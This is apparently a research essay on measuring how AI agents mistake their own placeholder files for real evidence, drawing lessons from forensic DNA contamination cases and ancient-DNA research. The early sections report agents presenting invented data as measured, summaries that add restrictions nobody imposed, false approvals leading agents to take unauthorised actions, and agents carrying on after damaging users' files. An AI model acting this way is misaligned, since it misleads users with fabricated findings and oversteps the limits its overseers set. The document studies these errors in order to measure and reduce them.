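
### Why the published figures don't multiply

The measured rates shouldn't be put into this formula together, because they count different things. The 34.2% is a share of runs, the 11% is a share of code blocks, and the 48 of 49 is the number of combinations in which a problem occurred at all. Some sources also lack a usable total. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. But there is no count of the runs without incident, and the reports leave out any damage that users didn't notice.

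Rates with matching units can still give the wrong answer if the steps are related. Suppose ten of the 20 traces in the example are data files and ten are scripts. Data files lose their origin 50% of the time, and agents misread 18% of the ones they encounter. For scripts, the rates are 10% and 2%. Two separate studies that each used equal numbers of files and scripts would report averages of 30% and 10%, as in the table. But the data files would cause 0.09 false discoveries per run and the scripts 0.002. The total of 0.092 is about 50% higher than the table's 0.06 because the traces that most often lose their origin are also the easiest to misread.

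Rates also depend on the setting, and a single sentence in the system prompt can change them. Chu studied agents whose summaries contained restrictions that nobody had imposed. When Chu replaced the system prompt's sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

The effect of those restrictions also didn't carry over well to new tasks. On the tasks Chu used to develop the study, the next agent asked for confirmation in 98% of runs with the invented restrictions and 59% when neutral filler replaced them. On new tasks, the number of runs in which it asked fell only from 126 to 119 of 148, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

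### A nearby measurement

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (October 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues measured how often coding agents' false beliefs end up as faults in their finished work. They ran four open-weight models on the same 100 software tasks and used a language model to extract 76,537 claims about the tasks and the existing code from the agents' reasoning in these 400 runs. An AI checker then compared each claim with the original code and documentation. After allowing for the checker's false alarms, they estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were wrong.

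Most of the wrong claims did no visible harm. Of the 212 successful runs, 205 contained at least one, but often the agent noticed the mistake later or its code didn't depend on it. In the 188 failed runs, the researchers searched by hand for wrong claims that led to a particular fault. They found 182 such claims in 127 runs, or about one for every 26 wrong claims the checker had flagged in the failed runs.

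In one case, an agent had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users. It considered whether capital letters mattered and settled on "Probably exact," meaning that a tag would be blocked only if its capitalization matched too. But the forum software converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

Wang and colleagues then replayed each failed run to just before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one key claim, and asked it to revise its code. The agent fixed the fault linked to that claim in 162 of the 182 cases (89.0%). It completed the task in only 21 cases (11.5%); most of the others failed because the code had other faults. The study doesn't report a comparison in which agents were just asked to look again, so some of the repairs might have happened without the correction. But the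 revisions were small, with a median of 13 changed lines, which suggests that the agents were acting on the correction.

The study excluded claims about the agent's own edits, so it can't give a rate for self-contamination, but its method would also work for measuring that rate. A researcher could tell an agent where a file came from just before it submits a report, and see whether it still reports the finding.

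### A direct experiment

An experiment that measures the mistake itself would need to vary who made the trace and whether the agent still has its history. The lake task would work well. In some runs, the server would be down and the agent would write placeholder temperatures. In matched runs, a simulated colleague would supply a file with the same name and numbers and describe them as the real measurements.

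| Who made the file | Correct use | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, as a placeholder | Leave it out or say it is invented | Report it as measured (self taken for other) |
| A colleague, as measurements | Use it as evidence | Discard it as a placeholder (other taken for self) |

The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Let the agent do some more work after the file appears, then save the conversation and the workspace.
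2. Restart each saved run several times, half with the full history and half with a compacted one.
3. Let the agent finish its report.
4. Have scorers who don't know the condition record how the report used the numbers.

The numbers are identical, so the agent can't use them to tell who made the file. It has to rely on what remains of the record or on clues such as a script left in the folder. The count should still include runs in which the agent reports the failed download and stops, because they show how often the first step doesn't happen.

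An agent may report placeholder data as real even when it can still see that it invented them, so the runs with full history provide a baseline. Compaction adds to the problem only if the error is more common without the full history.

Compaction can also remove other things, such as an instruction to report failures. Some of the compacted runs should therefore get the same summary with one added sentence saying who made the file. If the error disappears in those runs, the lack of that information probably caused it. Chu used a similar method, restarting agents from the same saved point after replacing or correcting individual sentences of the summary.

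The researchers also need a log of who made what, kept where the agent can't read or change it. Chu's tasks had a separate record of permissions for this purpose. For files, *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a harness that fingerprints the repository before and after every tool call. Comparing the fingerprints shows which files the call changed, even if the agent used a general shell command instead of an editing tool. Traces in databases or on outside services would need their own logs.

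### Separating ability from habit

An agent that labeled every file "not mine" would never wrongly claim a colleague's data, but it would mislabel every file it had made itself. Counting only one of these kinds of error would give the agent an error rate of either 0% or 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for memory tests, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one answer.

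Let H be the share of its own traces that an agent calls its own, and F the share of other people's traces that it calls its own. The function z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the agent can't tell the two apart, and a positive c means that it leans towards "not mine". Here are two invented agents:

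| Agent | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

Agents A and B are about equally good at telling their own traces from other files, but A fails to recognise 60% of its own and B only 30%. A prompt that made A more willing to claim files as its own could reduce its false discoveries without improving its judgement, but A would then also dismiss more real data. In the delayed word test by Ranjan and colleagues, the average scores without feedback give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.5.

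### Watching what the agent does

Asking an agent who made a file may prompt it to look for evidence it would otherwise have ignored, and there are signs of this in earlier experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 could often pick out a replaced reply when researchers asked about it, but models that only had to continue the conversation almost never mentioned one. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, agents using TC, Woolford's compaction method, sometimes searched the history for earlier design decisions when they had TC's explanatory notes, but never did so without them.

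So the main score should come from what the agent does with the file when nobody mentions its origin. The researchers can ask the question in a separate copy of the same run. *SWE-Touch* (Tan et al., 2026) already scores behaviour in a similar way. It uses a model to classify what an agent did after a user's edit as keeping the edit, acting against it or doing neither. Testing the edit and then keeping it counts as keeping it. The lake experiment could record whether the agent used the numbers as evidence, rejected them or did neither, and note separately whether it checked where they came from.

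AI scorers need checking as well. In Chu's study, two AI readers agreed closely about which summaries contained unsupported claims. But when Chu read 60 of the items without seeing their labels, he or she confirmed six of the seven cases the AI readers had identified and found 12 more. If AI scorers in the lake experiment were as cautious, they would underestimate the rate.

### How many runs are enough?

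The true rate can be above zero even if a study finds no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 100 runs, that rate is about 3%. In general, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a case.

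Small experiments give only a rough estimate of the rate. GPT-6.1 Terra kept its plan in none of 20 runs with Pi's default summary, but the confidence interval for that result extends to 16%.

Comparing conditions also takes many runs when the error is rare. Woolford and Suzuki planned 35 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 70%. An experiment would need about 300 runs per condition to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%.

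These figures assume the runs are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. On Chu's development tasks, 61 of the 64 confirmed restrictions came from three of the 24 task templates. Suppose 100 runs consist of five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.5. The runs then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the rate could still be as high as about 9% even if no cases are found. Adding tasks is better than repeating the same ones.

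Researchers need fewer runs to measure a rare error if they measure it in stages. Chu found false approvals in 14 of 1,094 summaries that one model wrote on new tasks, or 1.3%. Chu then restarted agents only from summaries with a confirmed false approval, nearly all of them by that model. The agents took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and in 7 of 120 when neutral filler replaced the false sentences, a difference of 14 percentage points. Multiplying 1.3% by 14% gives roughly one extra unauthorised action per 550 summaries. Multiplying the rates is reasonable because Chu measured the second only on summaries with a false approval. The estimate is still rough because Chu decided to pool those 120 runs after seeing the results.

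The same approach could measure false discoveries by saving runs in which the agent no longer has a record of making a trace, and restarting only those. But the rate would apply only to tasks designed to produce placeholders. To find the rate in everyday use, researchers would need to take a random sample of ordinary runs with complete logs and identify the source of every reported finding. If one run in 1,000 contained a false discovery, a sample of 3,000 would include about three such runs.

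## How do forensic laboratories catch DNA that came from their own staff and supplies?

Forensic DNA laboratories have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and some have published counts of how often it occurs. Police officers, doctors and laboratory staff handle the samples, and all of them shed DNA. To make a DNA profile, a laboratory copies certain short stretches of DNA many times and measures their lengths. The process copies these stretches from any human DNA in the tube, so a few skin cells from an officer can produce a profile as clear as an offender's. The profile doesn't show how the DNA got into the sample, just as the numbers in lake_temps.csv don't show that a script produced them.

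### The Phantom of Heilbronn

For years, police in Germany, Austria and France hunted a woman whose DNA had turned up at about 40 crime scenes, the earliest from 1993. The crimes ranged from restaurant break-ins to the murder of a policewoman in Heilbronn, Germany, in April 2007. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Pannen bei der Erhebung und Auswertung von DNA-Daten* (2009), a parliamentary question with the government's reply, lists five special police units and six prosecutors' offices that worked on the case in Germany. *16 Years of Following False Clues*, from the German metrology institute PTB, reports that the investigation took nearly 20,000 working hours and cost around €25 million. Time magazine reported that no security camera ever recorded the woman and that witnesses sometimes said she looked like a man.

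In early 2009, investigators were trying to identify a burned body found in 2002. They tested fingerprints that a male asylum seeker had given with his application years earlier, and found the woman's DNA on them. Because the prints were a man's, they repeated the test with a different cotton swab and did not find her DNA. That March, prosecutors announced that the DNA belonged to an innocent woman at a Bavarian packaging company involved in making the swabs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *'Phantom killer' was actually DNA mix-up*.

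State police had been looking into possible contamination since April 2008, The Local reported. But they had little reason to doubt most of the matches, because a woman could have committed any one of those crimes. The 40 matches were no more independent than an agent's notes that all trace back to the same file, yet each new match seemed to confirm the earlier ones.

The supplier defended its swabs by pointing to their quality certificates, but a sterile swab can still carry DNA. Sterilising kills microbes, while the DNA in a dead skin cell can remain intact enough for a laboratory to copy. Destroying DNA takes different treatment. *Cleaning protocols in forensic genetic laboratories* (2024) found that fresh household bleach and the disinfectant Virkon left no DNA on laboratory surfaces that could be copied, though the ten laboratories surveyed all used different cleaning agents.

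The factory worker had nothing to do with the Heilbronn murder. In November 2011, police found the officers' stolen pistols in a camper van used by three members of a neo-Nazi group, and the murder weapons in the three members' home. The former head of the Heilbronn task force described these finds to a state inquiry, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Die Aufarbeitung der Kontakte und Aktivitäten des NSU* (2015).

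### A hospital examination and a plastic tray

In 2008, a Melbourne court convicted Farah Jama of raping a woman found unconscious at a nightclub. Jama said he had spent the night with his critically ill father across the city, and his father, brother and a friend supported his account. According to *DNA in the dock* (2018), the jury instead believed a forensic scientist who put the chance that the DNA was someone else's at one in 800 billion. Jama spent 16 months in prison before prosecutors conceded that they couldn't rule out contamination. The journalist Liz Porter concludes in *The Crime That Never Happened* (2012) that there was no rape.

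The retired judge Frank Vincent reviewed the case in 2010 and traced the likely source of the error to the hospital where a doctor took the woman's samples. About a day earlier, the same doctor had examined another woman there after she had sexual contact with Jama. If his DNA entered the sample in that room, the laboratory could have done everything correctly and still reported a false link. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that Vincent also criticised sloppy medical examinations and professionals who relied on DNA evidence without understanding it.

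Adam Scott's DNA got into the wrong sample inside a laboratory. In October 2011, LGC Forensics found a partial profile matching Scott's on one of six swabs from a woman who had been raped in Manchester. The lab estimated the chance of an unrelated person matching at about one in a billion. Police charged Scott with rape on this evidence alone, although he denied having been in Manchester.

In *Report into the circumstances of a complaint* (2012), Andrew Rennison, then the UK's Forensic Science Regulator, reconstructed what had happened. A few days before the laboratory tested the rape samples, its robots had processed Scott's saliva from an unrelated spitting incident. The robots mixed each sample with chemicals in one cell of a disposable plastic tray. A technician then loaded used trays as if they were new, and some of Scott's DNA passed into the rape sample.

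The laboratory had an early warning when a blank (a control that should contain no DNA) processed with the rape samples produced a strong profile. Staff attributed this to a single contaminated tube or pipette. On 11 October they also discovered that someone had reused trays in another batch, but they didn't check far enough back to find the earlier mistake.

In December, phone records showed that Scott's phone had been in Plymouth, far from the scene, a few hours after the attack. The detective asked for more tests. The laboratory first retested the liquid it had already extracted from the swab and got the same result, because that liquid still contained Scott's DNA. It then made new extracts from the swabs and did not find his DNA. Prosecutors dropped the case on 7 March 2012, after Scott had spent more than four months in custody.

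Tray positions in the robot's log then showed how the contamination had happened. Scott's saliva and the rape sample had occupied the same position in separate runs. The blank contained traces of a sample from an unrelated case in Wiltshire, and those two had also shared a position. The technicians had kept no record of who loaded the trays, so Rennison couldn't identify the person responsible. LGC compared all roughly 26,000 samples processed this way and found no other contamination.

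### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | Route it closes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves, masks, suits and lab coats | Staff shed skin cells or saliva onto a sample | DNA picked up on the outside of a glove |
| Separate staff and rooms for suspect and scene samples | Someone carries a suspect's DNA to crime evidence | DNA from another crime sample |
| Single-use items | An earlier sample leaves DNA on equipment | DNA on a new item, or an item that someone reuses |
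| Blanks | Chemicals or equipment add DNA during testing | DNA that entered before testing or affected only one tube |
| Chain of custody | Someone swaps, opens or misplaces an item unnoticed | DNA transferred during properly recorded handling |
| Elimination databases | DNA from staff or suppliers passes for an offender's | DNA from anyone who isn't in the database |
| ISO 18385 | Workers leave DNA on supplies during manufacture | DNA that reaches the item after manufacture |

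These safeguards can fail even when staff follow the rules. LGC already kept crime samples and suspects' reference samples at separate sites, but Scott's saliva had arrived as a crime sample, so it went to the same site as the rape swabs.

*Positive impact of DNA contamination minimization procedures taken within the laboratory* (Basset and Castella, 2019) compares contamination at a Swiss laboratory in the three years before and the three years after it moved to a new building, with stricter rules on clothing and separation. Offices in the new building were outside the laboratory area. Staff changed disposable coats between zones, wore two pairs of gloves and left their phones and pens outside. Where possible, the person holding the swab no longer touched packaging, cameras or keyboards. Contamination by laboratory staff fell from 17 cases to 4. The new rules did not apply at crime scenes,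 and contamination by police fell only from 129 cases to 102, a change that could be due to chance.

The laboratory had also begun using robots for most samples, which may explain part of the improvement. The police figures show why laboratory rules alone aren't enough. In the UK, the Forensic Science Regulator issued separate guidance on contamination at crime scenes in 2023, and in January 2026 added *Forensic science activities*, on interpreting and communicating results.

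American laboratories use blanks at more than one stage. *DNA Error Rates* (Butler, 2015), a presentation by a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, lists reagent blanks and negative amplification controls among the standard checks. A reagent blank goes through both extraction and copying, while a negative amplification control goes through copying only. If DNA appears in the reagent blank but not in the amplification control, it probably entered during extraction.

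Neither control will reveal DNA on a collection swab unless the laboratory includes an unused swab in the test. That swab may be clean even if others are contaminated, since not every swab in the Phantom case carried the woman's DNA. If one in 100 swabs were contaminated, a laboratory would need to test about 300 unused swabs for a 95% chance of finding the DNA.

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when, and where they kept it. In an inquiry into evidence from two burglary-type scenes, the Forensic Science Regulator could trace a blood swab from a window frame, where its collection was timed to the minute, to the police store where it should have gone into the main freezer. Such a record can narrow down where contamination happened, but it can't show that a sample was clean when it was sealed.

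### Databases of people who might have left DNA

An elimination database holds the DNA profiles of people who might accidentally contaminate evidence. The laboratory checks each profile from a crime against this database before treating the profile as a lead. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has recommended such databases since 2009 (Nogel, Pádár and Kovács, 2025, *Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe*). ENFSI advises including laboratory staff, cleaners, investigating officers and others who attend crime scenes.

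ENFSI also recommends storing unidentified profiles from blanks and sharing them between countries, since the DNA may come from people who made the supplies. If a laboratory had found the Phantom's profile on an unused swab, sharing it this way could have warned other laboratories even if no one knew who the woman was.

Elimination databases find contamination that other checks miss. *Contamination during criminal investigation* (2016), a Norwegian study, compared the profiles of 51 police officers with about 25,500 samples and found 16 cases of contamination that nobody had noticed. It also showed that DNA on the outside of an evidence bag could reach a sterile swab during routine handling, so an officer can contaminate a sample without touching it.

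Nogel (2026), in *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases*, proposes that laboratory software block any profile from entering a national database until staff have run this check. The timing matters because European countries search one another's databases automatically, so a contaminated profile can produce false matches abroad before anyone notices the error.

The international standard for supplies is ISO 18385, which the Phantom case helped to bring about. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of human DNA on products used to collect, store and analyse forensic samples. Products that meet it can be labelled "Forensic DNA Grade", according to SelectScience's *Preventing DNA Contamination*. The label doesn't mean that a product is completely free of DNA, and the German government told parliament in 2009 that a complete absence of DNA would remain impossible to achieve.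 A detectives' association wanted manufacturers to print their workers' DNA profiles on each package, but the government rejected this as disproportionate and discussed adding the workers to elimination databases instead.

### How often laboratories find contamination

*Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak, 2014) presents five years of records from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where staff report any quality problem, whether or not it affects a case. The yearly figures in *Forensic Science Quality Management* (Kleuskens, 2015) add up to 2,190 reports from 472,127 DNA analyses between 2008 and 2012, or about one report per 216 analyses.

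Of these reports, 501 involved contamination. Nearly half of the contaminations appeared in controls, as they should if the controls work, and 179 affected crime samples. Staff accounted for 135. A larger group of 311 came mostly from other samples, which a staff database wouldn't catch. (Ancient-DNA laboratories can add a tag to each sample's DNA to detect this kind of mixing.)

Most errors never reached a court or prosecutor. The institute knew of 21 cases in which it had reported a wrong match or wrongly ruled one out. Seven of these included a false match, about one per 67,000 analyses. Thirteen of the 21 errors happened after the laboratory analysis, for example in interpretation or reporting, so cleaner equipment wouldn't have prevented them.

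Other countries have since published contamination figures, but they count against different totals.

| Records | Contaminations found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Forensic Institute, 2008–2012 | 501 | 0.11% of DNA analyses |
| Austria, over 17 years | 347 | 0.75% of trace samples |
| Switzerland, 2011–2015 | 709 | 1.15% of profiles sent to the national database |
| One Swiss laboratory, 2012–2017 | 260 | 0.33% of traces analysed |

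The last laboratory's rate would be about 1% as a share of the profiles sent to the national database, which is how the row above is calculated. That is three times its rate as a share of traces, because most traces never produce a profile good enough to send.

A higher count can also mean better detection. The Dutch institute found 72 contaminations in 2010 and 158 in 2011, when it introduced a more sensitive method and its elimination database was also growing. In the UK, the checks had identified 2,811 contamination events by April 2023, and the authorities had removed 2,145 crime-scene profiles from the national database. Nogel and colleagues had no total to compare these figures with. The Nederlandse DNA-Databank's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) leaves out the Dutch elimination figures, which only the organisations involved receive.

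The Swiss national figures come from *Lessons from a study of DNA contaminations from police services* (Basset and Castella, 2018). Basset and Castella obtained details of 552 of the 709 cases and found that police officers were the source in 86% of these and laboratory employees in 11%. They estimate that at least 20–40% of contaminations went undetected because the people responsible weren't in the database.

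### What a match is worth if laboratories make mistakes

The one-in-a-billion figure in Scott's case measured how rare the profile was and did not include the chance of a laboratory error. William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken showed how to combine the two in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003). They used a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of a reported match if the suspect is the source by its probability if someone else is.

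Let RMP be the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile, and FPP the chance that the laboratory reports a match when the profiles differ. Assume that it always reports a match when the suspect is the source. Then:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways to get a match with the wrong person. Either the profiles are the same by coincidence, or they differ and the laboratory wrongly reports a match. With an RMP of one in a billion and an FPP of one in a thousand, the denominator is 0.000000001 + 0.000999999999, or almost exactly 0.001. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1,000, rather than the billion that the RMP alone would give.

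| Chance of a false positive | Likelihood ratio, with an RMP of one in a billion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 999,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 |

Once false positives are much more likely than coincidental matches, a rarer profile barely strengthens the evidence. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the one-in-800-billion figure from Jama's trial would also give a ratio of about 1,000.

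Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a suspect is the source at 1 to 100. A ratio of a billion would raise them to 10 million to 1 in favour, while a ratio of 1,000 would raise them to 10 to 1, leaving about a 9% chance that he isn't the source.

The false-positive rate is difficult to choose. The Dutch figure of one false match per 67,000 analyses includes only known errors, and many of those analyses didn't compare a crime sample with an innocent person. The rate also depends on the case. Police found Scott by searching a database, so the relevant error was one that would produce his profile. The chance of an error producing a particular man's profile was tiny for most men in the database, but much higher for Scott because his saliva had been through the same laboratory a few days earlier.

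Kloosterman and colleagues therefore argue that average error rates are irrelevant to an individual case. They want laboratories to estimate the chance of an undetected error in that case, and to report it separately from the rarity of the profile if a court asks or something suggests a mistake. In Scott's case, the strong profile in the blank suggested a mistake.

### What the safeguards miss

Even a laboratory that adds no DNA of its own can link an innocent person to a crime, because DNA can reach the scene before the police do. In California in 2012, police charged Lukis Anderson with murder after finding his DNA on the victim's fingernails. Anderson had been drunk in hospital at the time of the killing. The paramedics who took him there went to the murder scene later that night and probably carried his DNA with them. The UK includes paramedics in its elimination database, but this identifies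 only their own DNA, not their earlier patients'.

A control can also reveal contamination without showing where it came from. *Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples* reports that in a Dutch trial of portable DNA equipment, a lane with no sample produced an almost complete profile of an unknown man. The profile matched nobody in the national elimination database, the Dutch criminal database or the manufacturer's workforce.

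Laboratories can also make the reverse error and dismiss real evidence as contamination. A police officer whose DNA turns up at a crime scene may have contaminated the evidence or committed the crime. Nogel recommends that after a match in an elimination database, the laboratory check whether the person had been at the scene or handled the item. If innocent contamination looks implausible, the police should investigate under the ordinary rules.

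Contamination can also hide a real profile. In 78% of the contaminated Swiss stains, the laboratory could identify only the contaminating person's DNA. Investigators took and analysed a new sample in just 18 cases, and 12 of these produced a different profile.

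## How did ancient-DNA research learn to recognise its own contamination?

A forensic laboratory can compare a suspicious DNA profile with those of its own staff. Ancient-DNA researchers keep staff profiles too, but excavators, curators and visitors may have handled a museum bone for a century before it reached the laboratory, and nobody can collect samples from all of those people.

There is also much less original DNA to find. After death, the body's own enzymes cut up its DNA. Water and oxygen then keep breaking the strands and altering their bases, the four chemical letters of the genetic code. At 15 °C, this damage would destroy all usable DNA in about 100,000 years. Cold slows the decay, and in 2022 researchers reported two-million-year-old DNA from frozen ground in Greenland.

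Until the mid-2000s, most studies relied on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which repeatedly doubles a chosen stretch of DNA. Thirty doublings turn one molecule into about a billion. Mitochondria, structures in the cell, have their own small genome, and one cell can contain hundreds or thousands of copies of it. If a piece of bone has 50 usable copies of a stretch of mitochondrial DNA, a single contaminating skin cell with 500 copies would supply about 91% of the result. The real share would probably be higher, because damage stops the copying enzyme on many of the old strands.

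*Re-inventing ancient human DNA* (2015) recounts that the first ancient human sequence, from a 2,400-year-old Egyptian mummy, turned out to be modern contamination. Researchers then split between those inclined to believe most published results and those who dismissed many of them.

### Dinosaur DNA from a coal mine

In November 1994, Scott Woodward's team at Brigham Young University announced that it had copied DNA from 80-million-year-old bone fragments found in a Utah coal mine. The sequences came from cytochrome b, a mitochondrial gene, and matched nothing in the public databases. The team took this as a sign that the sequences weren't contamination.

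Birds are the closest living relatives of dinosaurs, so dinosaur DNA should resemble bird DNA, but these sequences didn't. Woodward told BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that the link with birds was a fairly new idea and that dinosaurs had probably existed long enough to become very diverse.

Hans Zischler and colleagues in Munich found that the "dinosaur" sequence was almost identical to a little-known fragment of human DNA, which offered a simpler explanation. Cells occasionally copy pieces of mitochondrial DNA into the chromosomes, where the pieces mutate separately. People therefore carry old, altered versions of cytochrome b as well as the working gene, and the fragment was one of these. Connor (1995), in *Doubts cast on dinosaur DNA claim*, quotes Woodward, who had seen the new evidence but still thought the DNA came from a dinosaur.

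The chemistry makes that very unlikely, because the bone was about 800 times older than the limit for DNA survival at 15 °C. Woodward had checked extensively against known living animals, but such a search, like a check against a forensic elimination database, can rule out only sequences that someone has already recorded.

### Two results from one Neanderthal bone

In 2006, two groups published nuclear DNA from the same Neanderthal bone, found in Vindija Cave in Croatia. James Noonan's group reported no sign of interbreeding with modern humans, while Richard Green's data suggested a great deal. Wall and Kim (2007), in *Inconsistencies in Neanderthal Genomic DNA Sequences*, analysed both datasets with the same method. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

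| | Noonan's data | Green's data |
|---|---|---|
| Bases analysed | 36,490 | 750,694 |
| Split between Neanderthals and the ancestors of Europeans | 325,000 years ago (135,000–557,000) | 35,000 years ago (33,000–51,000) |
| Neanderthal share of European ancestry, assuming a split 325,000 years ago | 0% (0–39%) | 94% (81–100%) |

Green's data didn't fit the fossils, which show Neanderthals as a distinct group at least 250,000 years ago. Wall and Kim suspected contamination with modern human DNA. Because old DNA breaks into short pieces, they expected the contamination to be concentrated in the longer fragments, so they sorted Green's fragments by length. Fragments of up to 50 bases gave a result much like Noonan's. Those of more than 100 bases were closer to the human reference sequence than two Hausa people from West Africa are to each other.

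Wall and Kim then estimated the amount of contamination. At positions where living people differ, one variant is usually older and shared with chimpanzees, and the other is newer. The newer variant appeared 21.8% of the time in the short fragments and 32.9% of the time in Green's data as a whole. In modern human DNA, they expected 37.0%. If a share c of the data is modern and the short fragments are purely Neanderthal, then:

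21.8 × (1 − c) + 37.0 × c = 32.9

c = (32.9 − 21.8) / (37.0 − 21.8) = 11.1 / 15.2 ≈ 73%

This estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval of 51–97%, and one result counted against contamination. Changes seen only in the Neanderthal sequence come mostly from damage, so contamination should have made them rarer in Green's data than in Noonan's, but they were about as common in both. A higher rate of sequencing errors in Green's data could explain this, and Wall and Kim found indirect signs of one.

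The data alone only weakly favoured contamination. They were about three times as likely under a model with 78% contamination as under one with no contamination and 94% Neanderthal ancestry. The second model was implausible mostly because of the fossils and earlier genetic studies. Green and colleagues argued in 2009 that fragment length is an unreliable guide to contamination, and that contamination can be measured directly only at positions where Neanderthals differ from all living people.

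A much larger Neanderthal genome, published in 2010, showed that people outside Africa do have a little Neanderthal ancestry, which the team estimated at 1–4%. That is far below 94% but within the interval for Noonan's data. Anyone who had ruled out interbreeding because of the contamination would have made the opposite mistake.

### A checklist and its critics

The field already had rules for avoiding such mistakes. In 2000, Alan Cooper and Hendrik Poinar published nine criteria for accepting DNA as ancient.

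| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| An isolated work area | Copied DNA from earlier experiments can get into new samples |
| Blank reactions | They reveal DNA in the chemicals or equipment |
| Plausible behaviour of the DNA | Short stretches should be easier to copy than long ones, because old DNA is broken |
| Repeated results | A contaminant that entered one tube should not recur |
| Cloning of the copied DNA | Reading individual copies can reveal a mixture |
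| Replication in a second laboratory | One laboratory's contaminant should not appear in another |
| Tests of other molecules | DNA is unlikely to survive where proteins have decayed badly |
| A count of the starting molecules | If there are few, damage or stray DNA can dominate |
| Tests of associated remains | Animal bones from the same site should also contain DNA |

Many studies ignored the list, and a sample could pass much of it and still mislead. Researchers in Leipzig showed this with two cave bear teeth, about 30,000 years old, from a cave in China. The proteins were well preserved, the blanks were clean, and two extractions from each tooth gave human DNA. One tooth twice yielded a sequence that differed from more than 6,000 known human ones. The researchers then cloned the copied DNA and read 40 clones, which contained 20 different human sequences. Even a tooth from one person should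 have only one.

The teeth were already contaminated when they reached the laboratory, so the blanks were clean and repeating the extraction gave the same result. A second laboratory might well have found human DNA too.

Gilbert, Bandelt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing ancient DNA studies*, objected that the criteria weren't foolproof and had in practice "replaced the use of thought and prudence". Which checks matter depends on the sample. If a bone from a moa, an extinct flightless bird, yields a sequence that is related to living birds but distinct from them, the sequence is evidence against contamination, because it can't have come from the people who handled the bone. A human sequence from a human bone could have come from them. *Cryptic Contamination and Phylogenetic Nonsense* (2008) notes that results from ancient human remains stayed controversial even when they met the criteria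 of 2000.

*To Clone or Not To Clone* (2011) keeps the recommendations but opposes using them as a simple checklist, although a checklist gives reviewers something definite to ask for. It asks researchers to explain why they chose each method. Satisfying Cooper and Poinar's criteria, for example, would not be enough to justify cloning.

Cooper himself used a test that wasn't on the list. In 2000, a US team reported growing a bacterium from inside a 250-million-year-old salt crystal. *Ancient DNA Comes of Age* (2005) describes how Cooper's group took dust from the top of Oxford's natural history museum and copied its DNA with the same primers as the US team (primers are the short sequences that determine what PCR copies). Some of the results fell within the range the US team had reported.

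Russell Vreeland, who led the salt-crystal study, put the chance of a contaminant at one in a billion. Such an estimate can include only the routes of contamination that someone has thought of. The dust test showed that these sequences also turn up in ordinary dust, so finding them is weak evidence of great age. It can't show that a modern bacterium got into this particular crystal, and Vreeland's team had grown a living organism rather than just copying DNA.

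### Moving in one direction

A finished PCR tube contains billions of copies of DNA, so a droplet too small to see could hold more copies than there are original DNA molecules in a bone. Laboratories therefore extract old DNA and prepare it for copying in an isolated room, then carry the sealed tubes elsewhere to copy and read the DNA. Poinar (2003) recommends putting the isolated room, if possible, in a separate building where nobody else does genetic work.

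Staff also have to move in that direction. *Mitochondrial DNA Evidence for a Diversified Origin of Workers Building Mausoleum* (2008), a study of workers who built the tomb of China's first emperor, explains that staff could otherwise bring DNA back on their skin or clothes. The researchers accepted a sequence only if independent extractions agreed and every blank was clean.

The clean room at the University of Illinois is kept at a higher pressure than its surroundings, so its filtered air flows out through an anteroom to the hallway. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis of Mid-Holocene Individuals from the Northwest Coast* (2013), staff may not enter after visiting a laboratory that handles modern DNA. The laboratory keeps a database of sequences from its own staff and anyone else who may have touched the remains before the analysis.

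As in forensic laboratories, blanks that start at different stages help to show where stray DNA entered. One starts at extraction, and a library blank starts later, when the laboratory attaches short artificial sequences to the ends of the DNA fragments so that a machine can read them. (The resulting collection of fragments is called a library.)

A single blank, a PCR tube with water in place of a sample, can miss occasional contamination, so Poinar suggests running 20 blanks every so often. If stray DNA gets into one tube in 20 on average, 20 blanks have a 64% chance of catching it.

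Blanks can't reveal modern DNA that was already in the bone. Similarly, running the plotting code from the lake example on an empty folder would show whether the code adds its own numbers, but not whether lake_temps.csv was sound.

### Evidence in the DNA itself

PCR copies only the stretch between its primers, so the natural ends of the molecule stay hidden. Sequencing machines introduced in the mid-2000s could read short fragments whole, which let researchers see how long each one was and how its ends had decayed.

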